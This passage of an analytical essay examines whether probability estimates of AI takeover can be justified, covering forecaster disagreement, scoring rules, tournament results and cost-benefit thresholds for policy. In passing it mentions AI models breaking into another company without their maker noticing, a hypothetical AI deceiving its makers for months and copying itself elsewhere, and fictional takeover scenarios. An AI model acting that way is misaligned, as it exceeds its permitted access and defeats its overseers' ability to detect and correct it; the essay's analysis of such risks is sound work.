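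The critics also reply that beliefs can be consistent with one another and still have no basis, an objection that also applies to people whose numbers never change. Someone who gives an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, and a 20% chance that they won't, has broken no rule of probability. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that Bayesian numbers can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs, but objects that the public hears an expert's "10%" as a finding. When epidemiologists gave figures for COVID, they had infected populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology. Gold finds nothing comparable behind figures for AI extinction.

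In Bayesian reasoning, people who start with different estimates converge if they see enough evidence. Suppose one person starts at 10% and another at 0.1%, and both learn of an event that is three times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. The first moves to 25% and the second to only 0.3%. The second person would need nine independent pieces of evidence this strong to go above 90%. The two would also have to agree on how strong each piece was, and people disagreed widely about that after the Hugging Face break-in. Until such evidence exists, a person's figure mostly reflects their starting estimate.

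Averaging many people's figures can't make up for this, because it cancels errors in opposite directions but keeps any error that everyone shares. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who gives 5% in a report on some new danger. A few readers remember the number and give something close to it when asked, others defer to those readers, and soon 5% is the moderate position. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

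### What Hinton concedes

Hinton has never presented his estimate of 10% to 20%, one of the most quoted figures, as a calculation. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called it a "wild guess" in a CBS interview in April 2025, and he used the same phrase with CNN in August 2026. Harford reports that he told the BBC the following month that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to notes on an episode of the podcast Keen On America, he said the number means that "nobody's got a clue what's going to happen".

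The event the number refers to has also changed. On CBS, Hinton talked about AI taking control. Three months later he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). By the autumn of 2026, people were quoting his 10% to 20% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Someone who had calculated the chance of one of these events would not expect the same answer for the others.

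Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the figure was "not grounded on science". In *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton answers that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. That is sensible, but passengers would assume that someone had inspected the bus, and if they learned that the 10% was a wild guess, they would want to know what had prompted it. Huang is right that the number did not come from science, but Hinton may still have good reasons to worry.

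Hinton treats one claim as more than a guess. He told CBS that the chance of AI taking control is very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that nearly all experts can agree on this. The agreement is weaker than he suggests, because a quarter of the AI experts in the extinction tournament put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.25% or less. Some of them may have thought a takeover without extinction was more likely, but the 1% lower bound also needs an argument.

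### Guess, informed guess and estimate

Critics use "guess" for everything from an offhand number on television to the estimate in Carlsmith's long paper. Asking what could change a number is more useful than calling it a guess.

| Grade | What could change the number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | Mood, the wording of the question or someone else's number | A layperson's 5% for a giant eruption at Yellowstone |
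| Informed guess | Facts that the forecaster has named, by an amount that is a matter of judgement | Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe by 2070 |
| Estimate | New data, by a rule that anyone can apply | The chance of a large asteroid impact |

In titotal's Yellowstone example, a friend called Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes, has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, and so says 5%. The scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Ed's modesty led to an overestimate because knowing little about an event is no reason to think it has a 5% chance.

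Carlsmith's figure is better than Ed's because a reader can see what it depends on. If companies turned out to have little reason to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans, Carlsmith's second premise would become less probable, and the overall figure would fall. But no rule determines by how much, so two careful people could revise the figure differently after learning the same fact. Two astronomers who add the same new impacts to the asteroid record, by contrast, should get nearly the same estimate.

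A figure is only as reliable as the weakest step used to produce it. The 3-in-a-billion figure for terrorism is a guess, even though it comes from a formula and data on thousands of attacks, because it relies on a guess that the trend continues far beyond the data.

By this test, none of the published figures for AI takeover is an estimate. Hinton's 10% to 20% is a guess because, although he knows neural networks, he has not shown how his knowledge leads to that number. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is slightly better. He based it partly on Anthropic's lack of a plan for aligning a superintelligence, so a convincing plan should lower it.

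### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined in 2010 what happens when an expert argues that a disaster is extremely unlikely. The argument might contain a mistake. The probability of the disaster then has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument unsound) × P(disaster if unsound)

When the argument gives a tiny probability, the second part can be far larger than the first. Even good physicists make such mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

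The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI before the end of 2030 was one in a million. Suppose a forecaster has an argument for that figure, is 95% sure it is sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it were unsound. The possibility that the argument is sound adds a little under one in a million to the forecaster's overall estimate, and the possibility that it is unsound adds 5% of 1%, or one in 2,000. The overall estimate is therefore about 500 times the argument's figure. A better argument that lowered the figure to one in a billion would barely change this estimate, but checking the original argument for mistakes could change it a lot. For an overall estimate near one in a million, the forecaster would need to think the chance of a mistake was no more than about 1 in 10,000.

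The same reasoning counts against Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the argument for it is sound, and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be about 97.5%, which leaves a 1 in 40 chance of avoiding doom instead of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who gives 99.99% has to be almost certain that every step in a long argument about unprecedented technology is right.

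Figures in the middle change much less. With the same 95% chance that the argument is sound and the same 50% estimate if it isn't, an argument for 10% gives a total of 12%. This may partly explain why cautious people tend to give such figures, but it doesn't show that the figures are right. The size of the correction depends on the probability someone would give if the argument failed, which can also be very low. If Ed's geology textbook turned out to contain a mistake, a giant eruption in the next 50 years would still be unlikely, because such eruptions have been rare.

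Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. Forecasters who allow for error therefore have to use judgement for both estimates, even if they started with a good model.

### Ranges

A single probability doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another is bent in an unknown way. Before any tosses, a sensible person might give each a 50% chance of landing heads. If each then lands heads five times in a row, the fair coin's chance is still 50%, but the bent coin's rises to 6 in 7, or 86%, under Laplace's rule. Someone who had given 50% for the fair coin and "anywhere from 5% to 95%" for the bent one would have made this difference clear before the tosses.

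Narayanan and Kapoor write that a forecaster's true belief about something as uncertain as AI takeover tends to be a wide range, and that reducing it to one number raises the question of which number to choose. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 30%, the middle value is 1% but the average is about 10%. Two people who both believe this could report 1% and 10% and appear to disagree.

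A range can also mislead. Amodei's 10% to 25% looks more cautious than a single figure, but it rules out 5% and 40%, which requires good evidence. It is unclear whether such a range covers everything the speaker considers possible or only the most likely values. Hinton's range of 1% to 99% is easier to defend because it rules out so little, but it still shows that he thinks people can neither dismiss the danger nor regard it as certain.

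Ranges are most useful when the forecaster explains what would move the estimate towards either end. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a takeover by 2050 between 0.1% and 30%, and explain that it would be near the bottom if models from different companies reliably report one another's plots, and near the top if one company gets a year ahead of the rest and can't tell what its AI is aiming at. Both ends would still be judgements, but other people would know what to check.

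## Whether forecasters' records can support the figures

People often trust forecasts without an explanation if the forecaster has a good record. A farmer who knows nothing about atmospheric physics may plan the harvest around a weather service that has usually been right. A good record could support a probability figure for AI takeover in the same way, but only if scores on past forecasts can show who is good at judging very unlikely events, and if that skill carries over to AI.

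### How to score a forecast

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave a 70% chance of rain gets 0.3², or 0.09, if it rains, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, here with the minus sign dropped, so the same forecast gets 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry. Lower is better on both scores.

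Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. If the chance of rain is 70%, saying so gives an average Brier score of 0.21, while saying 50% gives 0.25 and saying 100% gives 0.30. The review *Forecasting* (2020) explains that proper scores encourage experts to be honest before anyone knows the outcome.

For rare events, the two scores behave very differently:

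| Forecast | Brier score if the event doesn't happen | Brier score if it does | Log score if it doesn't happen | Log score if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| One in a million | Practically 0 | Practically 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.3 |

If the event doesn't happen, someone who said 1% scores barely worse than someone who said one in a million, although the first probability is 10,000 times the second. If it does happen, the logarithmic score separates them clearly, but the Brier score hardly does.

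Seismologists have to choose between these scores, because large earthquakes are rare too. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) uses an example in which the true chance is 0.1%, similar to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake around L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. On average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance, such as 0.3%. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero is the worst possible, because a single earthquake makes the penalty infinite.

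### Waiting for a result

Tetlock's usual remedy for vague predictions is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that this falls short when the event is human extinction. People could only ever record that humanity survived, so whoever gave the lowest probability would always score best.

Survival is also very weak evidence about moderate figures. If Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade is treated as exactly 10%, it implies a 90% chance that people will still be alive in 2036. A forecast of one in a million implies a chance of nearly 100%. If people do survive, an observer who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right should favour the second by only 53% to 47%. Williams's 70% within three years is easier to test, since survival would move the same observer to 77% against 23%. But Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown,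 so the forecast could not be scored if either occurred. Yampolskiy's 99.99% has no deadline.

The organisers of the 2022 extinction tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, so that they could score them without waiting for the outcomes. The best way to win is to work out the truth, provided that careful thought brings everyone closer to it and nobody has a better clue to what others will say. In tests on the effects of Covid policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for AI, where extra effort turns up little evidence. The tournament's medians are also public now, so participants in a repeat could do well by staying close to them.

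### F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable", an argument that would apply even if people could wait for results. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know the true probability of each event. F always states it, and G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

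According to their footnote, F and G differ only on the 1% of events with true probabilities below 1%, and F's advantage is small even there. Averaged over all events, that advantage is tiny compared with the luck in each forecaster's score. The number of forecasts needed for 95% confidence is (1.645 × s / d)², where s is the typical size of the luck in the gap between their scores on one question (its standard deviation) and d is F's average advantage.

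The footnote gives only rough orders of magnitude. The full calculation gives about 2 billion forecasts under the logarithmic score and 2 trillion under the Brier score, so Narayanan and Kapoor understate their case for the situation they describe.

But in that situation F and G forecast different events. F may get a run of unlucky questions while G gets lucky ones, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts for this to even out. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers, and get identical scores, on 99% of them, so luck could affect the gap between their scores only on the rare events.

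| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Luck per question, different events | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Forecasts needed, different events | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Luck per question, same events | 0.005 | 0.000058 |
| Forecasts needed, same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |

About 100,000 questions would therefore be enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of them would concern events with true probabilities below 1%. Since F and G agree on the rest, an organiser could ask only these 1,000. About five of the events would happen, which is so few that the normal approximation behind the calculation is rough, but it can't be wrong by anywhere near the factor of 20,000 or more that separates the two situations.

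Large exaggerations of small probabilities are easier to detect than smaller ones. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million, the forecasts would imply that about three should happen, with only a 5% chance that none did. A few hundred questions could therefore expose a forecaster who habitually gives 1% to one-in-a-million events. Exposing one who gives such events a chance of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions.

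For AI takeover, however, the original problem remains, because there is only one such event to forecast. Asking about 300 versions of it wouldn't help, because if no AI ever seeks power, all 300 answers will be "no" for the same reason. Someone could also have a perfect record of forecasting rare bank failures and floods and still exaggerate the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's election record wouldn't lead anyone to take the announcement seriously. The reference class problem also makes it unclear which other questions would fairly test someone's ability to forecast AI takeover.

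A record with few disasters can also make the worse forecaster look better. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that when forecasts of rare events are compared, the effective sample size is the number of those events, not the number of forecasts. When few have occurred, a standard statistical test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which one is better. Coelho applied the test to forecasts of large losses on seven stock indices, using 250 days at a time. The remaining days contradicted the test's ranking in 18.4% of cases when it significantly favoured the less cautious model, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious one. A decade with few or no AI disasters could similarly make people who dismissed AI risk look more skilful than they were.

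### The tournament's first results

The tournament also included short-term questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts against these answers and found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them near the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

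But neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

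| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

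If the four results were independent, the full set would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' figures as under the superforecasters'. But all four probably came about mostly because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 advice that anyone who gives these figures any weight should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. They relied on earlier research in which trained forecasters did better than specialists. In this tournament the two groups tied overall, and the specialists did better on AI. But predicting how quickly test scores will rise is different from predicting whether an AI will seize power, so the experts' advantage doesn't show that their 3% is a better estimate of extinction risk than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

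The institute compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. The comparison could have missed a weak connection, because it used only 38 questions and the participants had similar skill. For now, though, neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

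More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which roughly means AI as capable as people in every area. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Reasons to suspect the figures are too high

Since scores can't show whether the takeover figures are too high or too low, people on both sides look for biases that might have distorted them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of these biases push the figures up. Believing that AI can transform the world is a reason to become an AI researcher, and colleagues then reinforce the belief. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a large overlap between forecasters and members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AI.

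*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* provides some evidence of this kind of sorting. It surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. But 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so concern was not limited to a small group. The clusters could also have formed after people entered the field. If a movement worried about AI has influenced superforecasters, it has not led them to give high figures, since their median for extinction was only 0.38%.

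Group pressure may also influence the figures. Narayanan and Kapoor think that naming a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months and few changed their minds, which is evidence against strong pressure between the groups but doesn't rule out pressure within each one. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI, and people tend to share a worldview with their friends.

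Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose the high end of their range, because a forecast of zero can bring an infinite penalty. But a forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% would expect to do best under either score by giving the average, 1%, rather than the high end. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that proper scores reward the average, though they think the median might better describe what a person believes. As with Bates's simulations, however, the average is the better guide to how worried to be. Nor could anybody impose a penalty for underestimating extinction after it had happened. The incentive could matter more for smaller disasters, because survivors could still score the forecasts.

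The figures that reach the public may be more extreme than forecasters' figures in general. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that even a foolish prediction of a rare event can win praise if the event happens, and that forecasters who "know one big thing" tend to make overly extreme predictions. The remedy is to judge forecasters on all their predictions, including those about disasters that didn't happen. Harford describes how Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, instead heavily advertised his successful forecasts, though his methods didn't work especially well.

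### Reasons to suspect they are too low

People may also find it hard to believe in events without precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and don't examine them. They argue that people who want governments to restrict freedom because of high figures have to justify those figures. This puts the burden of proof on those people, but the figures could still be too low.

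The best evidence for this bias comes from forecasts of AI progress, which have remained too cautious since the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

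Experts associate faster AI progress with more danger, though one doesn't automatically lead to the other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5% if it was rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. On these figures, an expert who switches from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress should multiply their estimate of the risk by about five.

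Other results suggest that forecasters are not generally reluctant to predict change. In the 2022 tournament, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Predicting no change was also more accurate than individual forecasters were. They seem to have underestimated AI in particular, and it is unclear whether the same mistake affects their forecasts of AI's effects on people.

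### AI forecasters and smaller disasters

Human forecasters get tired, and months may pass between surveys. The project Harford described, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), avoids both problems by asking AI models instead. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in September 2026. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the project runs every week. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The published figure is the median of four leading models' answers.

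The most severe outcome is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the immediate cause. At launch, AIRO gave such a catastrophe a 0.47% chance of happening by the end of 2030 and a 6% chance by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Harford later reported less than 5% for 2050. The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a fivefold difference despite their access to the same internet. Human experts on the institute's panel had estimated 2% on a similar question a few months earlier.

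Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But they share the human blind spot about AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

Within a few years, people could check AIRO's probabilities for smaller disasters against what happened. AIRO measures severity in deaths, illness or money, so a disaster that does $220 billion of damage is on the same level as one that kills 100,000 people. A good record on these questions might come mostly from predicting expensive cyberattacks, which would be weak evidence of skill at predicting mass death.

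Mathematics also limits what such a record can show. Someone who forecasts the size of a loss gives a probability to every possible size, and the largest sizes form the "tail" of the forecast. According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), Brehmer and Strokorb showed in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. A forecaster could be almost perfect on losses of a few billion pounds and badly wrong about losses a thousand times larger without this showing in the average score. Researchers can examine forecasts of extreme outcomes separately, but only after some have happened.

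Small disasters could still change the estimate of a large one, by an amount that can be calculated from the experts' own answers. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Any catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also meet this threshold. Learning only that some event will meet it should therefore raise the experts' estimate for such a catastrophe from 2% to about 3% (2 divided by 62).

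The details of a small disaster could matter much more than the fact that it happened. The experts and superforecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A power cut caused by an AI's error would reveal little about whether a capable AI would hide its aims. If investigators found that an AI had spent months deceiving its makers and copying itself elsewhere, that would be directly relevant to the takeover argument, even if nobody died.

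A disaster can also change the risk it is supposed to measure. Some of the institute's forecasters expected early disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. An accident could therefore both show that AI was more dangerous than people had thought and make a later catastrophe less likely.

Some expert forecasts can be tested fairly soon. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or harm on a similar scale to things like privacy and democracy. If those figures are right, we should expect about two such catastrophes, and if the risks are independent, there is at most a 15% chance of none. Five years without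 one would suggest that these experts overestimate the chance of catastrophes of that size, but it would be much weaker evidence against an undetected AI that was still waiting to act.

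## Whether such figures should guide decisions

A government deciding this year whether to restrict AI can't wait until 2050 to find out which forecasters were right. Narayanan and Kapoor think it should ignore the takeover figures, because a government needs reasons it can explain. They don't object to researchers producing such figures or companies consulting them in private.

### Reasons that people can examine

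Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster doesn't have to explain the odds on a horse race, because people can ignore them. But a company can't ignore an order to keep its model's weights secret. An official who issues that order because of a forecast has to explain the forecast to the people the order harms, and has to get that explanation from the forecaster. If the forecaster says 10% and can't explain why the figure isn't 1%, the official can't explain it either.

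This is a good argument against using a number alone as a reason, but a government can have other reasons. It could point out that OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, that OpenAI didn't notice, and that Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Anyone can check these claims and argue about what follows from them. Governments already regulate medicines this way. They require the maker of a new drug to show that it is safe, without first estimating the probability that it isn't.

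The principle also protects people outside the AI companies. Someone who never agreed to take the risk could reasonably reject the belief that powerful AI will stay under control, and could ask why the state lets companies act on that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This position is easy to defend if leaving the companies alone is harmless, but people disagree about whether it is.

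Probability figures can also fail to convey how worried someone is. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited a p(doom) of 15% as a sign of techno-optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times smaller. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

### Distraction and fear

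Shendruk argues that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing and from the people who profit by it. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses, lists more than 1,600 incidents. In one, scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Harford adds dangers that need not involve AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and warns that the worst risks are the ones people stop watching.

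Neither of them gives evidence that worrying about takeover reduces the effort people put into other problems. It might, since officials have limited time, but some of the work overlaps. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company and worried people who expect a takeover, and better rules for testing AI agents would address both concerns. Anyone who calls takeover a distraction from larger dangers is comparing risks, which takes at least rough estimates. Harford reports that the AI forecasters in the AIRO project put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5% and of one caused by AI at less than 5%. Someone who rejects both figures needs another basis for the comparison.

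In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026), who builds computers for a living, recalls a prank from the first year of college. Cantrill and some friends told a room full of people writing term papers that a computer virus was spreading. People switched off their machines and lost their work, and some didn't believe the pranksters when they confessed. Cantrill sees the same irresponsibility in Hubinger's post, which implies that a newborn has a greater than 10% chance of being killed by AI before middle school. The public has to trust experts on subjects it can't check, so when experts spread fear, the number of frightened experts begins to look like evidence.

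The comparison fails in one respect, because Cantrill knew there was no virus. Many people suspected that Hubinger's post was marketing, as it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) answers that leading figures in AI have said much the same for years. That makes a marketing stunt less likely, but it doesn't support the number, and Cantrill could reply that repetition is how the fear spreads. An expert who sincerely believes in a danger should speak up and publish the evidence along with the warning. But false alarms and missed alarms both do damage, and deciding which to risk requires some idea of how likely the danger is.

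### When a rough figure is enough

Gowers argues for taking even a poorly understood risk seriously. If mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Gowers was not convinced that the risk was high when joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, but thought that not knowing how worried to be was reason enough to want more people to study it.

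The same reasoning gives a rule for any protective measure. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L, which has probability p. On average it prevents a loss of r × p × L, so it is worthwhile if

p > C / (rL)

Suppose a government values the loss from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. It is considering two measures that would each remove a tenth of the risk: a $1 billion inspection programme and a $100 billion slowdown. The table applies the rule to the median estimates from the 2022 extinction tournament, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

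| | Inspections ($1 billion) | Slowdown ($100 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above which the measure is worthwhile | 0.01% | 1% |
| Average loss prevented if the risk is 0.38% | $38 billion | $38 billion |
| Average loss prevented if the risk is 3% | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Who should support it | Both groups | Only the AI experts |

The two groups can therefore agree on the inspections without resolving the eightfold difference between their risk estimates. A sensible way to use such figures is to find the probability at which a decision would change, then check whether the plausible estimates fall on both sides of it. If they all fall on one side, a more precise figure would not change the decision.

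If the figures fall on both sides of the threshold, the rule can also be used to estimate the value of better information. Suppose the government considers 0.38% and 3% equally likely. Choosing the slowdown now would bring an average net benefit of $69 billion. If a study first revealed which figure was right, the government could skip the slowdown in the low-risk case, and the average net benefit would rise to $100 billion. The study would therefore be worth up to $31 billion for the slowdown decision, but nothing for the inspection decision. Nobody knows how to carry out such a conclusive study, but even a partial answer could be worth a great deal.

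The public argument is mostly about the probability p, although r, the share of the risk that the slowdown would remove, is just as important and no easier to estimate. If the slowdown removed only 1% of the risk instead of 10%, it would be worthwhile only if p were above 10%, and neither group should support it. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what difference a policy would make, and can't learn this from a p(doom).

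A policy could also increase the risk. A slowdown, for example, might restrain careful companies while a careless rival caught up. If it had a 40% chance of cutting the risk by a fifth and a 60% chance of raising it by a fifth, it would raise the risk by 4% on average, and no value of p could justify it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, a higher probability of catastrophe strengthens the case against restrictions, so they can oppose restrictions without showing that the probability figures are unreliable. But they leave the argument that restrictions would increase the risk to a later essay.

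### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The value chosen for the loss, L, can matter more than the value chosen for the probability, p. The $100 trillion above includes only lost output. Valuing each of eight billion lives at $1 million raises the loss to $8,000 trillion. The slowdown then becomes worthwhile above a probability of about 0.01%, so both groups should support it.

Some people go further and count everyone who might ever be born. Suppose extinction would prevent 10 million billion future lives. A policy that caused a million deaths but cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would then be worthwhile if that risk exceeded one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the reward is infinite. They think such reasoning strongly influences people in AI safety.

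Reasoning of this kind can justify almost anything, including opposite policies. Someone could claim a two-in-a-billion chance that restricting AI will cause extinction, perhaps because people will lack the technology to survive a later disaster. Nobody can measure that chance or the chance of an AI takeover, so the decision depends on which scenario someone happened to think of.

One option is to ignore all probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. But a government that applied this rule to one activity at a time would ignore a thousand separate activities that each carried a one-in-two-million chance of disaster, even though together they would carry a chance of about one in 2,000. Another option is to cap L, though any particular cap is hard to defend.

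The Pascal's wager objection is much weaker against people who believe the probability is 3% or 10%. If a bridge had a 3% chance of collapsing, nobody would compare closing it to Pascal's wager. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, which is why they insist on evidence for the 1%. The objection applies when someone defends a policy by citing a 10% risk, can't support the figure, and then says that a one-in-a-billion risk would be enough.

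### Planning without a probability

Companies and governments can prepare for a danger without agreeing on its probability. One way is scenario planning, in which they imagine several futures and check how their plans would fare in each. Harford takes an example from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book *Scenarios*. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but had not thought seriously about whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have left the company with the wrong products.

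A company also can't learn what to guard against from a 10% figure for AI takeover. Better protection for model weights would have hindered Sable but done nothing about Agent-4 or the robots in Critch and Tsimerman's story that gradually gain jobs and rights. A planner would look for measures that help in more than one of these stories. The stories can be improbable as long as they differ, but a planner can still miss a danger that nobody has written a story about.

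Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Such a policy has other benefits, B, which offset its cost, so under the threshold rule it is worthwhile if p exceeds (C − B) / (rL). For example, a $1 billion programme to repair hospital software that prevents $2 billion of damage from ordinary cyberattacks is worthwhile even if the chance of an AI takeover is zero. Another reader of their essay asked whether policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Repairing hospital software would pass that test too, but it might be far too little, so a government that adopted only such policies would in effect be betting that the risk was low.

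### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly rely on a third method, the if-then rules in their safety frameworks. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must add certain protections. One of OpenAI's thresholds, quoted in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, is that a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, note that laws in California and New York now require leading AI companies to publish such frameworks and follow them.

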